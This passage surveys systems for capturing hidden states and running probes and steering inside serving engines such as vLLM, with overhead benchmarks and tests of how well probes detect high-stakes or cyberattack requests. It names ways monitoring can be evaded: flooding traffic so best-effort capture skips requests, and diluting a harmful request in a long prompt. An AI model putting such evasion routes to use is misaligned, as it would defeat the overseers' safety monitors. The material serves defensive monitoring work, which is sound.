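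vLLM has since added its own way to save hidden states. vLLM keeps them in the same paged memory system as the KV cache, so that capture works with prefix caching and with prompts split over several passes. This takes up memory. In vLLM's example, which saves four layers of Qwen3-8B, the hidden states would take up 32 KB per token, or 22% as much as the model's keys and values. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, from the team behind DMI-Lib, notes that vLLM's documentation recommends the feature for training other models and for offline analysis.

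The same team compared the two systems in ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. At a batch size of 32, vLLM's feature cut prefill throughput by 41.7% and DMI-Lib cut it by 2.7%, although DMI-Lib captured many more kinds of tensor. At a batch size of one, the losses were 20.4% for vLLM and 14.0% for DMI-Lib. DMI-Lib seems to have a fixed overhead per pass that matters most when the pass is short. None of these figures includes the overhead of writing the data to permanent storage.

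### How DMI-Lib captures and exports a tensor

DMI-Lib replaces the Python hook with a hook point, a module that a developer can place anywhere in a PyTorch model with two lines of code. When a pass reaches the hook point, the module runs a native operator, which is compiled code that PyTorch treats like one of its own operations. The operator launches a kernel that copies the tensor elsewhere in GPU memory. DMI-Lib installs its hook points before vLLM records the CUDA graphs, so every replay includes the copy. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes an independent system, LMSM, that takes the same approach, using a native capture operator inside the compiled model to write to fixed addresses.

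DMI-Lib copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a block of GPU memory reserved in advance. The engine can reuse the original tensor's memory as soon as the copy is made. New tensors go after earlier ones in the buffer. When the writing position reaches the end, it returns to the start, where the earlier data should already have been moved to the CPU. After each copy, the GPU writes a 64-byte record to a second, much smaller ring, normally in CPU memory. The record gives the tensor's position and length and marks it as ready.

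The record doesn't identify which requests the tensor's rows belong to. The engine has that information before the pass begins, so DMI-Lib stores it in a separate queue on the CPU. In the warranty example, a queue entry for layer 12 would assign 1,360 rows to the customer's prompt and the remaining 40 to other people's answers. Hook points run in a fixed order, so the first entry in the queue always matches the first tensor out of the buffer, and the GPU never has to wait for the CPU to label a tensor.

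A CPU thread keeps checking the small ring. Once enough tensors are ready, the thread transfers them together while the model keeps running. Another thread moves the data to ordinary CPU memory, because the memory that receives fast GPU transfers is limited. DMI-Lib then matches each tensor with its queue entry, splits it by request and sends the pieces to a database.

If tensors arrive faster than the link can carry them, the buffer fills up. The operator can reduce the volume beforehand by disabling hook points, which removes their copy kernels from the graph. DMI-Lib offers two policies for the remaining excess. Complete capture, the default, delays the next pass until the buffer has space. Best-effort capture skips some requests so that the model can continue. Before each pass, the CPU writes a list of which requests to keep. The copy kernel reads this list from a fixed memory address,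 so the selection can change without changing the CUDA graph.

Under best-effort capture, the operator can prioritise requests that match a pattern, or drop the most recently added requests so that those about to finish are more likely to have complete records. Dropping the newest requests is risky for security monitoring, because an attacker could flood the system with traffic to leave them unobserved. LMSM instead fails any request whose capture doesn't run and sends the user a fixed refusal.

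Internal states can also go uncaptured when the engine isn't overloaded. vLLM caches compiled models between starts, so it could load one compiled without the capture operator. LMSM prevents this by including its capture settings in the key that identifies a cached model. The example code in DMI's repository turns the cache off, which probably slows server startup.

### Overhead in offline batches and online serving

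For the main offline tests, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on one H100, using 500 requests sampled from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The last two rows below come from prefill-only tests designed to overload the link.

| Test | Capture points | DMI-Lib overhead | Overhead of other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, hidden states and logits | 34–42 | 1.0–3.3% | Hugging Face with a rewritten generation loop 20.0–42.5%, NNsight 21.4–57.2% |
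| Offline, seven points per layer | 224–280 | 0.4–6.8% | PyTorch hooks 34.0–59.8%, NNsight 54.1–71.2% |
| Prefill only, small set | not stated in the text | 12.9–31.6% | not given |
| Prefill only, all points | 325 | 574.9–725.9% | PyTorch hooks 807.0% |

The offline baseline was Hugging Face Transformers without capture. Dedicated serving engines are generally faster, so the same delay could take up a larger share of their running time. The online tests are more relevant to live use because they compare DMI-Lib with plain vLLM. Requests arrived randomly at average rates from 1 to 256 per second, and each tool exported all layers' hidden states. Yu and colleagues report an average overhead of about 6% under moderate load. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

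The reported increase in time per output token stayed below 10% up to 16 requests per second. At that rate, with ShareGPT's average conversation of 760 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B would export about 3 GB per second, a twentieth of the nominal capacity of the H100's link. The link is therefore far from full, and the overhead comes mostly from other sources, such as the additional kernels and coordinating transfers. If the server could keep up with 256 requests per second, it would export 51 GB per second, and the link would become a serious constraint.

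With a 2 GB ring buffer, the largest batch that fit on the GPU fell only from 124 to 116 requests when PyTorch compiled the model, and from 183 to 180 when it didn't. Hugging Face's built-in hidden-state output ran out of memory at a batch size of 64 in one offline test because it keeps all the states on the GPU until the batch finishes.

The offline tests kept the database in memory. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the run took 1.3% longer with a database in memory than without one, and 4.8% longer with a database on disk. An operator who wants a permanent record can expect to add a few percentage points to the headline figures.

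The tests with 325 capture points had a much higher overhead because they included attention scores, which required a slower attention kernel that writes the scores to memory. An overhead of 575–726% means the work took roughly seven to eight times as long. Larger ring buffers only postponed the slowdown, as expected from the bandwidth calculation in the previous section. In one overloaded test, best-effort capture reduced the overhead from 692.0% to 55.8%, but the operator lost the data from the skipped requests.

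### Capture points that change the output

The position of a hook point can change how the GPU does the arithmetic, so capturing a tensor can change the model's output even though copying alone shouldn't. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Capturing values, MLP inputs and outputs, or logits left the output identical to the last bit. Capturing queries and keys changed it slightly when the model used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in serving, but not when it used 32-bit numbers.

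The difference comes from rounding. Fused operations can exchange intermediate results in 32-bit format, but a hook point between them forces the GPU to store the result in the model's 16-bit format. In bfloat16, numbers between 1 and 2 are spaced about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 would become 1. Such errors are usually harmless, but they can change which token comes next when two have almost equal probability, and the answers with and without the hook point may then diverge.

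This matters most for debugging, because an engineer who reruns a failed request with additional capture points may get a different answer from the one the customer saw. The operator could avoid this by using the same capture points in both runs, or by choosing positions where the engine already writes the tensor to memory.

### One layer compared with all layers

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a far lower overhead than any of these tests. The paper is mainly about alarm thresholds, but it includes a small timing test on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Capturing one layer's hidden states added no measurable delay at a batch size of one and a 0.067% delay at a batch size of eight. A forward pass at batch size one took about 26 milliseconds, and the captured tensor took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text.

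The number of layers explains much of the gap. In Yu and colleagues' online test, DMI-Lib added 0.3 milliseconds for Llama-3.1-8B across 32 layers, or about 9 microseconds per layer. At that rate, a single layer would add 0.04% to a 26-millisecond pass, which is similar to Gao's result. The estimate is rough because both times used to calculate it are rounded to a tenth of a millisecond.

Gao's figure covers only extracting the tensor, while Yu and colleagues also moved the data to the CPU. Copying 41 MiB within an H100's memory should take around 0.03 milliseconds, but sending it over a PCIe 5.0 link takes at least 0.7 milliseconds. If the model had to wait for that transfer, it would add 2.6% to a 26-millisecond pass. Gao's measurement therefore supports using a probe that reads one layer on the GPU, though it doesn't include the probe's own running time. It would be a poor guide to the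 overhead of exporting all layers.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post from February 2026, describes a much larger system that also captures one layer. Goodfire needed hidden states for three billion tokens to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It modified a copy of SGLang to collect them. The texts already existed, including the model's own earlier answers, so the engine only had to run prefill. Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly help decode, to keep the changes simple.

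The model ran across eight GPUs. Goodfire captured the hidden state just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so it didn't have to be assembled later. The engine copied each tensor to a buffer on the GPU, and a separate CPU thread transferred it from there, much as in DMI-Lib. Another thread compressed the data, wrote it to disk and matched each row to its text. The matching was complicated because SGLang mixes texts in a batch and splits long ones over several passes.

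Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second with capture running, so ten nodes could finish the job in about six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Each node therefore wrote only around 150 MB per second, which a PCIe link can easily handle. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. It doesn't report the speed of the modified engine without capture, so the overhead is unknown. Harvesting one layer is therefore practical on a trillion-parameter model, but users who expect a steady stream of tokens would put different demands on the system.

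### From small models to larger fleets

Yu and colleagues' main tests used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the overhead should shrink on larger dense models, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the hidden state's width, while the size of the hidden state grows only in proportion to its width. Exporting all layers produces 16 bytes per million operations for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 bytes for the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, so the link has more time to transfer each byte with the larger model.

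Splitting a model over many GPUs could cancel out this advantage. Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.7–3.3% for Qwen3-14B on up to four GPUs, but this was an offline test with requests of equal length. Their design for DMI-Lib also covers models whose layers or experts sit on different GPUs, but they report no timings for these arrangements. Large deployments may also move KV caches between machines or to CPU memory, and this traffic can compete with capture for the same links. Yu and colleagues list better scheduling of such transfers as future work.

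The online tests sent requests for 30 seconds at each rate and reported median delays. The median can stay flat even when one request in a hundred stalls because the ring buffer is full, and operators often set targets for those slow requests. Thirty seconds is also too short to reveal a slow memory leak or a database that gradually falls behind. The test conversations were short, whereas a coding agent may send a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which makes prefill, the phase that produces data fastest, a much larger part of the work.

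DMI-Lib's developers ran nearly all of these comparisons, including those with competing tools, and describe the software as a research preview. It supports Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families. A company with a different model would have to add support and test the overhead itself. It could measure the overhead by sending copies of the same live traffic to two identical servers, with capture running on only one, and comparing their slowest 1% of requests over several days.

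## Benchmarks of running checks and steering inside the engine

DMI-Lib and similar tools send hidden states to the CPU, where another program analyses them. An operator can avoid the transfer by compiling the check into the sequence of GPU operations that the engine runs on every pass. The check can then finish early enough to change the token that the pass produces. Blum and colleagues built ORIGAMI, an extension of vLLM, to run both checks and steering this way. They first described it in July 2026 under the name xMIx. Their benchmarks cover probes, steering, attention scores and SAEs.

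### Four properties of a check

Researchers often publish a probe or steering method with its own modified version of the model's code, so an operator who wants two methods on one server has to merge the two versions by hand. Blum and colleagues looked for a common form in the 20 methods they reviewed. In their scheme, a developer specifies a method by four properties: whether it reads or writes internal values, the condition under which it acts, its position within a layer, and the layers it covers.

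| Method | Read or write | Condition | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness probe | Read | Last token only | Hidden state | One |
| Jailbreak detection | Read | Last prompt token only | Attention scores | Several |
| Knowledge editing | Write | None | Hidden state | One |
| Truthfulness steering | Write | None | Outputs of attention heads | Several |
| Conditional refusal | Write | Similarity to a stored vector | Hidden state | Reads 12, writes 15–23 |
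| Expert steering | Write | Router scores | Router scores | Mixture-of-experts layers |

The last method applies only to mixture-of-experts models, where a small router in each layer scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Changing those scores changes which parameters process the token.

The developer writes the four properties as a short declaration. ORIGAMI's compiler turns it into kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programs, and places them at predefined points in the model. Templates cover common operations such as adding a vector, and developers can supply their own kernels for the rest. The predefined points lie between a layer's components, so ORIGAMI does not change the heavily optimised kernels inside those components. Developers cannot run arbitrary Python in the middle of a pass, but vLLM can record all of the compiler's output in its CUDA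 graphs.

### Conditional refusal within a single pass

Conditional refusal makes a model decline harmful requests without changing how it responds to others. The developer prepares two vectors, a condition vector c that represents harmful requests and a refusal vector v. At layer 12, a kernel compares each relevant hidden state h with c, for instance by cosine similarity, h·c/(|h||c|). If the result passes a threshold, later kernels add the scaled refusal vector αv to the hidden state at each of layers 15 to 23.

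With vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096, suppose h is (3, 4), c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the layer 15 kernel steers the request. If v is (0, −2) and α is 0.5, the kernel changes a hidden state of (2, 5) to (2, 4). For a request with a similarity of 0.3, it leaves the hidden state unchanged.

The kernel at layer 12 writes its result to a small buffer on the GPU, where the kernels at later layers read it. If the CPU made the decision instead, the GPU would have to stop after layer 12 and wait for the CPU.

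A CUDA graph replays the same operations every time, so the engine can't skip ORIGAMI's additional kernels in layers 15 to 23 when every request is harmless. Each kernel instead checks row by row whether to act. This adds about ten kernels to every pass. At 3 microseconds each, they take 0.03 milliseconds, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond pass.

### Choosing checks per request and switching them off

Different customers may need different checks on the same server. Because the mix of requests in a batch changes at every pass, ORIGAMI matches checks to requests with a bitmask that has one bit for each request-check pair. For 41 requests and six checks, it needs only 246 bits. The CPU fills in the bitmask before each pass, and each kernel reads its own bits to find the rows it should process. The bitmask stays at the same memory address, so the CUDA graph doesn't have to change.

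*vLLM-Lens*, a research plug-in for vLLM, does the same bookkeeping with PyTorch hooks. Users attach steering vectors to individual requests, and the plug-in works out which part of the batch each vector applies to. Blum and colleagues cite its developers' report that steering one layer reduces throughput by about 20%.

An operator may also want to switch a check off for everyone, for example because it raises too many false alarms. If the check is built into the CUDA graph, this would normally require a restart, and requests in progress would lose their KV caches. Blum and colleagues measured restarts of 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B, and attribute about 70% of that time to recording the graphs again. *Foundry* (2026), a study of slow startup in serving engines, explains that the engine also runs several warm-up passes before it starts recording.

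ORIGAMI keeps track of which operations in the recorded graph belong to which check. To switch a check off, it disables those operations between two passes, so the GPU no longer launches them. If the model runs on several GPUs, it makes the same change on all of them. Blum and colleagues report that this takes microseconds, but they also describe switching as three orders of magnitude faster than a restart, which would suggest tens of milliseconds. Either would be fast enough to switch a check on during an incident and off again afterwards.

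### Recovering attention scores with FlashInspect

Some methods need attention scores, which FlashAttention never stores. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, each attention head produces about 128 million scores. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so storing every score as a two-byte number would take around 260 GB.

FlashAttention also never has all the final scores at once. The softmax exponentiates each query-key product and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials over all keys. FlashAttention reads the keys in blocks and keeps a running sum, so the final divisor is available only after the last block, when it has already discarded the earlier products.

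FlashInspect, ORIGAMI's modified attention kernel, records only the scores above a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.4 and a token attends to four tokens, A to D, whose exponentiated products are 5, 3, 11 and 1. The kernel reads them two at a time. After the first block, the running sum is 8, so A has a provisional score of 5/8, or 0.625, and B has 0.375. FlashInspect keeps A and drops B. The second block raises the sum to 20, so C scores 0.55 and D scores 0.05. FlashInspect keeps C and drops D. A second, short kernel then divides the kept values by the final sum. A's score falls to 0.25, which leaves only C.

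The method can't miss a large score, because the running sum only grows and provisional scores can therefore only fall. It also limits memory use. A token's scores add up to 1, so at most ten can exceed 0.1. At that threshold, the 16,000-token prompt produces at most 160,000 entries per head and layer. The candidate list has to be longer because early provisional scores are too high, so Blum and colleagues allow 16 times as many entries. If the list still overflows, FlashInspect marks the request's output as incomplete, but this never happened in their experiments.

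On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2% and raised inter-token latency by 4.9%. Recomputing the attention scores separately reduced throughput by 19.9% and raised latency by 22.7%. When no active check needs attention scores, FlashInspect does the same work as FlashAttention.

The threshold makes FlashInspect unsuitable for some checks. IBM's test for prompt injection, for instance, adds up the attention from the last prompt token to the operator's instructions. If each of 640 instruction tokens received a score of 0.001, the total would be a substantial 0.64, but a threshold of 0.01 would remove them all. Recording chosen token positions would suit such a check better, and Blum and colleagues expect they could extend the kernel to do this without changing its structure.

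### Overhead of probes and steering

For the main benchmark, Blum and colleagues ran nine representative methods, one at a time, and compared total token throughput with unmodified vLLM's. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral Large (123 billion parameters). Mistral Large ran on eight A100 GPUs and the others on two. Each run sent 250 prompts as fast as the server would accept them, with 512 input and 128 output tokens per request. The researchers discarded the first three runs in each configuration and averaged the next seven.

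The mean throughput loss was 1.84%. A company that needs 100 GPUs for its traffic would need about two more to make up for it. Steering every layer reduced throughput the most, a probe on one layer was among the methods that reduced it least, and conditional refusal fell in between. Differences of a percentage point mean little here, because Qwen3 ran slightly faster with some of the methods than without them. The researchers traced this speedup to a change in how data lined up in memory.

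The first version of the paper also reported the 99th percentile of inter-token latency, which only the longest 1% of gaps between tokens exceed. Across seven methods and three models, it rose by 1.2%, about as much as the mean. Mean time to first token rose by 2.6%.

In another test, the researchers ran six checks together on Llama-3.1-8B and switched one off every 200 seconds while the server kept answering requests. They report that throughput was 9.7% below unmodified vLLM with all six on and matched it with all six off. The 9.7% loss is a little less than six times the average for a single method, so overhead seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of methods running.

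The throughput figures for this test don't quite match the percentages. Throughput was 6,815 tokens per second with the six checks on and 7,435 with them all off, a reduction of 8.3%. If the 9.7% figure is also correct, unmodified vLLM must have run about 1.5% faster than ORIGAMI with everything off. The gap may be noise, but a plausible cause is that inactive checks slow nearby operations, even though they launch no kernels of their own. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that attaching a check can split operations that the engine would otherwise fuse, and ORIGAMI doesn't restore the fused version when the check is off.

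Most of these tests measured speed without testing whether the interventions worked. Where no published steering vector existed for a model, the researchers used a random vector of the same length, which takes the same time to add. They did confirm that the refusal vector for Llama-3.1-8B worked as intended, and that ORIGAMI's outputs without steering matched vLLM's token for token.

### Serving with SAEs

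SAEs added far more overhead. One SAE raised mean inter-token latency by 2.6–9.1%, depending on the model, and SAEs on five layers raised it by 13.5–42.8%. Throughput fell by up to 29.9%. The company with 100 GPUs would need about 43 more to offset a drop that large.

These results are consistent with an estimate based on the bytes each GPU has to read. Llama-3.1-8B's weights are 16 GB, or 8 GB on each of two GPUs. An SAE encoder with 65,536 features for this model is 0.54 GB. If each GPU reads a full copy in every decode pass, one SAE adds 6.7% to the bytes read and five add 34%.

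SAEs also take memory from the KV cache. In Blum and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-70B, five SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. When the researchers disabled the SAEs' kernels but left the weights in memory, the server completed requests 12% faster. Returning that memory to the KV cache added another 20%, as the number of requests running at once rose from about 35 to 50.

The second gain is smaller than the 43% increase in concurrent requests because a larger batch makes each pass slower. Halfway through its answer, a request has 2.9 GB of keys and values, which the GPUs read in every pass along with the 140 GB of weights. They read about 243 GB per pass with 35 requests and about 287 GB with 50, which takes 18% longer. Dividing 1.43 by 1.18 gives an expected gain of 21%, close to the measured 20%.

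Returning the memory is harder than disabling the kernels, because the recorded CUDA graphs contain fixed addresses. ORIGAMI uses virtual memory, which separates the address a program uses from the physical memory behind it. At startup, it reserves more addresses for each layer's KV cache than it has memory to fill. When the operator switches off an SAE, ORIGAMI copies the SAE's weights to the CPU and assigns the freed memory to the unused cache addresses, without changing the addresses in the graphs.

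To switch the SAEs back on, ORIGAMI has to evict some requests from the cache. It evicts the newest, since they have made the least progress, and moves the remaining requests' data together to free whole pages. In the test it evicted 15 requests, whereas a naive approach would have evicted every request. The engine can still finish the evicted requests, but it has to process their text again. If each has 6,000 tokens, this takes around 20 seconds on four A100s running at half their peak speed. An engineer could reasonably switch on SAEs to investigate an incident, but not every few seconds in response to individual requests.

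Each SAE takes up 2.3 GB on every GPU, which suggests that each GPU holds a full copy of an encoder and decoder with about 65,536 features. If so, splitting the SAEs across the four GPUs would reduce the memory for five SAEs from 11.5 GB to roughly 3 GB per GPU. Keeping only the encoders would halve that.

### Why reported overheads differ between tools

EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a steering tool from Zhejiang University that also runs on vLLM. When a model loads, EasySteer recognises its layers by their class names and wraps each one. The wrapper changes the hidden state after the layer has run, so the developers don't have to rewrite every model's code. Users can limit steering to certain tokens, positions or phases of generation. If several vectors apply at the same position, EasySteer can add them together or use the one with the highest priority.

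They measured its speed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, running on one A6000, a 48 GB workstation GPU. The steering vectors contained only zeros, which kept the answers the same length in every test. Their measurements correspond to these losses in tokens per second compared with plain vLLM:

| Steering | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
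|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| One vector, all layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 23.0% |

Xu and colleagues call the overhead for single requests "consistently modest", but a loss of 34.4% is not modest. They also report that, when generating long answers in batches, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two older tools. Much of that advantage comes from running on vLLM, whereas the older tools run on Hugging Face Transformers. With a single request, EasySteer was only 2.0 times as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng.

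Blum and colleagues found much higher overheads for EasySteer in its general mode, which runs without CUDA graphs. Across four steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B, EasySteer reduced throughput by 56–82%, while ORIGAMI reduced it by no more than 6%. Different baselines probably explain most of the disagreement. In Xu and colleagues' test, plain vLLM produced 68 tokens per second for one request. The model's weights take up about 3.5 GB and an A6000 can read 768 GB per second, so the hardware should allow more than 200 tokens per second. This suggests that their baseline also ran without CUDA graphs. If so, the test doesn't measure how much throughput an operator loses by turning them off.

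EasySteer has since gained a mode that adds a single vector inside the CUDA graph. Blum and colleagues found its overhead comparable to ORIGAMI's. More complex steering uses a split mode, in which the engine replays part of the graph, returns to Python for the steering and then replays the next part. This reduced throughput by up to 39%. Splitting a graph can still be useful when an operation can't run inside one, because it keeps some of the graph's benefit. SGLang's developers use a similar technique and report that it made prefill 1.70 times as fast as running without graphs. But steering every layer requires many splits, and each return to Python slows decode most. According to Blum and colleagues, EasySteer's CUDA graph mode can't run probes, conditional steering or changes to router scores.

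Published figures for NNsight differ in the same way. Yu and colleagues measured overheads of 21–71% when NNsight captured internal states. Blum and colleagues measured a 154% increase in inter-token latency when it steered one layer. The increase was 443% for TransformerLens, a popular library for interpretability research, and 1.2% for ORIGAMI.

NNsight had a lighter task in Blum and colleagues' test than in Yu and colleagues', because adding a vector doesn't require copying anything to the CPU. But Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM using CUDA graphs, whereas Yu and colleagues compared it with Hugging Face Transformers, a slower baseline. If a pass took 42 milliseconds with NNsight, the overhead would be 40% compared with a 30-millisecond pass in Transformers, but 320% compared with a 10-millisecond pass in vLLM.

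The two groups also used different workloads. Yu and colleagues processed fixed batches offline, while Blum and colleagues sent as many requests as the server could take, which favors an engine that handles many at once. Across all of Blum and colleagues' steering and probing tests, NNsight and TransformerLens reduced throughput by 85–99.8% and raised inter-token latency by 154–494%. Even the 494% increase would reduce throughput by only 83% if the number of concurrent requests stayed the same, so the tools must also have processed fewer requests at a time. Yu and colleagues' figures are more useful to a researcher who already uses Transformers, and Blum and colleagues' to an operator who would have to give up a fast vLLM server.

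### Models split across several GPUs

When an engine splits a large model's matrices across several GPUs, each GPU usually has a full copy of the hidden state at certain points in every layer. Steering at such a point is simple in principle, since each GPU adds the same vector to its own copy. ORIGAMI's tests on Mistral Large used eight GPUs.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents a separate system for this setting, which runs models of up to 70 billion parameters on four A6000 GPUs. It uses DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that splits models across GPUs. Wrappers around the layers record the outputs of the attention step, the MLP and the whole layer for each new token, and can add a steering vector. Each of the three kinds of output takes up 2 GB for 1,500 tokens from a model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers.

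The system applies a logit lens to these recordings after the answer is complete. The delay lets the GPUs process all the tokens from a layer together, though it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-70B, the vocabulary matrix takes up 2.1 GB, so applying it separately at each of the 80 layers during generation would mean reading 168 GB for every token, more than the size of the model's weights. The drawback is that the lens can't flag a problem while the answer is still streaming.

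Desai and colleagues report a speedup of up to 41 times on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.6 to 25 tokens per second. Their baseline was a version of an older tool that runs the model again for every layer it examines, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of avoiding those repeated passes. They claim the system doesn't slow down generation, but they don't compare it with the same model running without the wrappers.

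Their own figures give reason to doubt that claim for small models. Four A6000s can read the 8-billion-parameter model's weights about 190 times per second, but the system produces only about 25 tokens per second, so the GPUs probably spend most of each pass waiting for the CPU or for data from one another. The 70-billion-parameter model runs almost as fast, at 20 tokens per second. That is surprisingly close to its hardware limit of about 22, given that the GPUs also need time to exchange data.

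Other problems in the paper make its measurements less reliable. One table's caption, for average speeds, still includes the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results". Another table lists steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers. The design seems sound, but these numbers aren't a good basis for capacity planning.

### Isolation and support for new models

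ORIGAMI is a prototype and lacks several features that Blum and colleagues say it would need in production. It doesn't strictly isolate the memory of different checks or verify that custom kernels are safe to use in CUDA graphs. A faulty kernel could therefore overwrite another check's results, or possibly another customer's KV cache. A company that writes and reviews all its own checks could accept this risk, but a cloud provider shouldn't run its customers' kernels on a shared server. ORIGAMI also can't apply different checks to requests that share a cached prefix.

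Developers have to place the attachment points by hand for each new model architecture. Blum and colleagues call this relatively straightforward, but it would delay monitoring whenever a company adopts a new architecture. The prototype works only with vLLM, although the researchers see no fundamental obstacle to supporting SGLang.

The main tests used A100s, an older generation than the H100. On a faster GPU, the model's own kernels finish sooner, so the fixed time to start each additional kernel takes up a larger share of the pass.

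## Controlled tests of how well internal signals detect problems

Timing tests like those of Blum and colleagues measure how much a probe slows a server, but not whether it detects anything. To measure detection, researchers run a trained probe on examples with known labels and count its errors. The most useful tests also give the same examples to a language model grader, because an operator without a probe would probably use that kind of grader instead.

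### High-stakes conversations on Llama-3.3-70B

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 8,000 training examples. GPT-4o first described pairs of situations, such as students discovering that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea and students running a compost project. It then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and several tones. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those that could be classified simply by counting the words they contained, such as "trivial", since a probe might otherwise learn to look for those words.

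The probes read the hidden states at layer 31 of 80. The researchers compared six ways of turning per-token scores into one score for the conversation, such as the average, the maximum or the last token's score. The last-token probe did worst. They chose an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, although a plain average did nearly as well.

The researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical transcripts, conversations with tool calls and statements about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these as well, and they kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.913 and 0.887, so the method doesn't require a very large model.

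The researchers compared the probe with language-model monitors that had 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some of these monitors on the synthetic examples and prompted the others to classify each conversation. The probe outperformed all the one-billion-parameter monitors and did about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. The strongest monitor was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though the paper reports its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The paper also reports two figures for a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, 0.877 and 0.916, so that monitor did either worse than the probe or equally well.

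The gap is clearer at a 1% false positive rate, where the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the monitors shouldn't be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only wastes some computation.

Labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run help considerably. Adding 32 conversations, few enough for one person to label in an afternoon, improved the probe's AUROC, and with more it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned monitors the same examples, which might have improved them too.

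The researchers also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". A harmful request could score lower when it followed a harmless one, such as a request to plan a three-day trip to Barcelona.

### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

Harmless text can hide a harmful request much more effectively when the prompt is very long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. Their probes read one layer near the middle of the model and differ in how they combine the tokens:

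| Probe | Score f for a prompt of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ |
| Attention | Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ] |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ) |
| Max of rolling means (one head) | maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ], where j covers the ten tokens ending at t |

xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, and yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to xⱼ. The vectors w, q and v are learned. In each head h, v determines a token's score and q determines its weight. In the last row, αⱼ is proportional to exp(q·yⱼ). A sigmoid turns the final score f into a probability, σ(f + b), as in the simple probe described earlier.

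Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score 8, while every harmless token scores −1. In a 40-token prompt, the mean score is (20 × 8 − 20)/40 = 3.5, a clear alarm. In a 10,000-token prompt, it is (160 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.98, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Attention helps only up to a point. If the probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 tokens carry a weight of 400 against 9,980, and the score is still only −0.65. MultiMax avoids the problem because it takes the highest token score in each head, which is 8 however long the prompt is. But a long prompt also contains more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. Suppose one of them scores 9 and has the same attention weight as its neighbours. The table compares the probes, using one head for each:

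| Probe | 40 tokens with an attack | 10,000 tokens with an attack | 10,000 harmless tokens, one scoring 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 7.6 | −0.65 | −1.00 |
| MultiMax | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Max of rolling means | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A ten-token rolling mean separates the two long prompts because a window fits inside the attack, whereas the stray token is averaged with nine harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues had tried a simpler version with unweighted 40-token windows. It did worse than their attention probe, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text.

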